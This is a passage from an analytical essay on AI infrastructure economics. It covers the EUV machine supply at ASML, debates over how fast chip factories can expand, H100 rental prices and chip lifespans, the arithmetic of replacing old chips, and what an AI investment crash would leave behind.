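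The argument is a good reason to expect more turbines, transformers and factories by 2029 or 2030 than past growth rates imply. It is a much weaker reason to expect more by 2027, because suppliers need time to build their own factories. Patel and Dean themselves suspect that skilled labor may become the most serious shortage.

### Single suppliers and slower industries

American shipyards in the Second World War used an outdated steam engine because many companies could make it. AI chipmakers have no comparable fallback, so a problem at ASML, TSMC or one of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory could delay the whole industry.

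By July 2026 customers had booked nearly all of ASML's expanded EUV capacity through 2027, according to Euronext. ASML's plans already allowed for Terafab, Musk's factory, so its machines won't add to the planned total.

*Dylan Patel* (2026), a summary of an interview with the head of SemiAnalysis, gives a ratio of about 3.5 EUV machines for each gigawatt of AI chips produced in a year. Chipmakers should have about 590 machines at the end of 2028. At that ratio, they could make about 170 gigawatts of AI chips a year even if they used every machine only for AI. That is well below the ceiling of 259 gigawatts estimated earlier for 2029 from wafer supply, and it would be too little for AI capacity to grow at the railways' rate that year.

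AI also depends on industries that grow much more slowly than it does, including memory, power equipment and electric grids. That lowers the high end of the range, especially after 2028, when AI will be less able to grow by taking a larger share of their output.

### Can money or AI speed up chip factories?

*John Coleman's Shortform* is much less optimistic about factories. Coleman, who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory in the United States, estimates that if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, chip production would grow only 20% to 30% faster. Capacity for advanced chips would grow about 17% to 18% a year instead of 14%, so after three years it would be only 8% to 11% larger than without such AI.

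Many steps in the AI buildout take a fixed amount of time. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength. An EUV machine takes seven to nine months to assemble and set up in a factory. A wafer can spend months going through thousands of steps, and an adjustment early on may cause a defect much later. AI could analyze the defects faster, but engineers would still have to run another batch of wafers to test a fix. Raising the share of working chips on a new process has historically taken one to two years.

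Coleman doesn't expect humanoid robots to help much, because machines already do nearly all the work in these factories apart from maintenance and repair.

Coleman gives ASML's output of EUV machines as 65 per quarter in one place and 65 per year in another. The yearly figure is correct. According to ASML's *Financial performance*, the company sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, out of 327 lithography machines of all types. It has capacity for about 65 EUV machines in 2026. The quarterly figure probably comes from sales of all new lithography machines, which Asianet Newsable reports were 67 and 66 in two quarters of 2025. The error matters because 65 per quarter would be 260 a year, and Coleman says that an increase from 65 to more than 200 a year within two years would be a reason to reconsider.

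These delays are hard to shorten, as Coleman says, but a delay doesn't by itself limit growth. Companies can build ten factories at once, even if each takes three years, provided they have enough machines and workers. The 20% to 30% figure also doesn't follow from the delays, and Coleman calls it a guess. The 14% baseline already looks too low. ASML's plans imply that the supply of advanced wafers will grow about 20% a year, which is more than Coleman expects even with extremely capable AI.

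Suppliers have also responded to demand faster than some experts expected. In March 2026 Dylan Patel expected ASML to make about 100 EUV machines a year by 2030. Four months later ASML was looking into making 105 to 110 in 2028. It began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Chipmakers can also get more wafers by upgrading the machines they have, and *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that sales of these upgrades were higher than expected.

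Paying ASML more wouldn't necessarily have sped this up, because it could already have afforded to expand faster. In 2025 it returned €8.5 billion to shareholders and invested only €1.6 billion in buildings and equipment, down from €2.1 billion the year before. Long-term orders probably matter more to ASML than higher prices, and its suppliers still have to train specialists and expand.

Evidence over the next two or three years could help settle the dispute:

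- **EUV output.** If ASML delivers well over 110 machines in 2028, the physical limits are looser than Coleman thinks. If it falls short even though customers pay in advance, they are tighter than Patel and Dean think.
- **Factory construction.** New chip factories usually take three to five years to reach high output. A large drop in that time would count against Coleman.
- **Time to reach good yields.** Money is unlikely to shorten this much, since chipmakers already spend heavily on it. If a process that used to take one or two years to perfect took six months, AI would be the likely reason.
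- **Turbine deliveries.** If prices double and makers still deliver only about 20 gigawatts a year, money isn't enough. If deliveries rise sharply within a few years, past caution was the main obstacle.

Coleman's view fits 2027 and 2028 better, because few more factories can open by then. Patel and Dean's view becomes more plausible toward 2030.

### How long AI chips last

Railway track and fiber last for decades. Estimates of how long AI chips last range from one to ten years, partly because some are based on when a chip breaks and others on when it stops being worth running.

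The evidence that AI chips wear out very quickly is weak. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports an unnamed Google specialist's estimate that chips in heavy use last one to two years, or three at most. Goedecke traces the claim to a pseudonymous tweet that quoted an anonymous paid expert, and says that records from supercomputers don't support it. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has said that chips shipped six years ago are still fully in use. Nvidia has an interest in claiming this, and she didn't say how many chips from that period have failed.

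*How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) cites an estimate that chips can physically last five to ten years but are worth running for only three to five. According to The Chip Letter, big technology companies assume a useful life of four to six years in their accounts, while critics think two to three is more realistic. Financial analyst Gil Luria estimates that chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years, SpaceDaily reports.

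Rental prices are a better test, because they show what customers will pay for an old chip. The H100 came out in 2022:

| Date | Price to rent an H100 for an hour |
| --- | --- |
| Peak | More than $8 |
| December 2025 | $2.10 |
| August 2026 | $2.69 |
| September 2026 | $3.28 |
| October 2026 | $2.74 in transactions, $3.53 advertised |

(The figures come from several price indexes, so small differences may not mean much.)

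Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), also by Kshirsagar, used the December price to argue that old chips were earning little more than their running costs. That seems too pessimistic. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and needs about 1.4 kilowatts with cooling and other overheads, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs 14 cents an hour. Staff, buildings and networking cost more, but are unlikely to account for most of the remaining $1.96 of the hourly price.

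Prices then rose, contrary to what the Princeton argument implies. The Korean report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributes the September increase to a shortage of newer chips. At the September price, an H100 rented out 80% of the time would bring in about $23,000 a year, much of what it originally cost. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives mid-October figures that suggest some of the increase didn't last.

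Kshirsagar's best point is that in a data center that has run out of power, an old chip takes up power that a better one could use. In September a B200 rented for $6.75 an hour, while the 1.4 H100s that use about as much power rented for about $4.70. At 80% use, switching would bring in about $14,000 more a year, so a $37,000 B200 would take about two and a half years to pay for itself. Switching is worth doing if the new chip lasts four years, but it isn't urgent.

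Four years is therefore a reasonable middle estimate of how long a chip stays in use, but the actual figure depends on the market. Owners keep old chips running longer during a shortage and retire them sooner during a glut. Early retirements would make a slump worse, because they would remove computing capacity just as companies were buying fewer chips.

### When new chips only replace old ones

Suppose that every chip lasts exactly four years, and that annual chip sales, measured by the electrical capacity the chips need, grow 1.8× a year to 27 gigawatts in 2026, then stay flat. The chips retired in 2027 are those sold in 2023, when sales were only 27 ÷ 1.8³, or 4.6 gigawatts.

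| Year | Chips sold, gigawatts | Chips retired, gigawatts | Share of sales that only replaces old chips | Chips in use at year-end, gigawatts | Growth in total computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 27 | 4.6 | 17% | 77 | 1.8× |
| 2028 | 27 | 8.3 | 31% | 96 | 1.6× |
| 2029 | 27 | 15 | 56% | 108 | 1.5× |
| 2030 | 27 | 27 | 100% | 108 | 1.4× |

By 2030 the whole year's output goes to replacing old chips, so total capacity stops growing in gigawatts. Computing power still grows 1.4× that year, because the new chips do about 3.8 times as much computing per watt as the four-year-old chips they replace. Replacement would take all of the output in 2029 if chips lasted three years, but not until 2032 if they lasted six.

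Short chip lives barely lower the estimate for the fast-growth scenarios, because replacements make up a small share of sales when sales are growing quickly. If sales grow by a factor of g each year and chips are replaced after four years, replacements account for 1/g⁴ of each year's sales. That is 10% at 1.8× and 15% at 1.6×, solar's growth rate.

Replacements matter much more if growth slows. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs projection that yearly AI capital spending will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or about 1.16× a year. If chip sales, measured in gigawatts, grew at that rate, more than half would eventually be replacements.

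Just keeping 108 gigawatts of chips in service would cost over $500 billion a year, assuming chips cost about $20 billion per gigawatt. Owners of fiber networks have no comparable expense while they wait for customers.

### What a crash would leave behind

After earlier infrastructure crashes, investors lost money, but other people could keep using what the investors had paid for. Kshirsagar argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that an AI crash might not have this benefit, because chips would be outdated before new companies could build much with them. By contrast, American railroad track from the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, and power plants from the 1920s and 1930s lasted 40 to 50 years.

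Kshirsagar also expects the owners of AI infrastructure to keep more of the gains than the owners of railroads and electric utilities did. Regulators eventually limited what railroads and utilities could charge, and those companies could not easily see which customers were using their services most profitably. Large AI companies can see how customers use their models and can offer competing products.

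The argument about short chip lives is right for the long run but too pessimistic about the first few years. Because the industry has grown so fast, about half of the chips in use at the end of 2026 were sold that year. In the example where chips last four years, if nobody bought another chip, about three-quarters of the 55 gigawatts would still be running at the end of 2028, half at the end of 2029, and none by the end of 2030.

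Rents would probably collapse during those years, which would hurt the owners but let universities, start-ups and other newcomers use far more computing than they can afford today. Cheap fiber helped internet companies in a similar way, though it lasted much longer.

A crash would also leave equipment that lasts longer than chips. Kshirsagar cites a McKinsey projection that 60% of AI infrastructure spending will go to computing hardware, 25% to power and cooling, and 15% to construction. At those shares, about $300 billion of Goldman's figure for 2026 would go to buildings and equipment that could outlast the chips. Chip factories would survive too, as would open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

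Patel and Dean warn that AI data centers have more power and cooling than most other uses need. They think the most lasting benefit might be a larger electric grid and an industry that knows how to build data centers quickly. They point to Crusoe, which built data centers for Bitcoin mining before helping to build OpenAI's Abilene site.

The leftover buildings would be most useful if demand for AI recovered. After the telecom crash, network operators met much of the new demand by adding equipment to existing cables. AI companies could likewise put new chips into existing data centers. If chip factories had spare capacity, that could take a few months, compared with about two years for a large new site, so the recovery could be faster than the original buildout.
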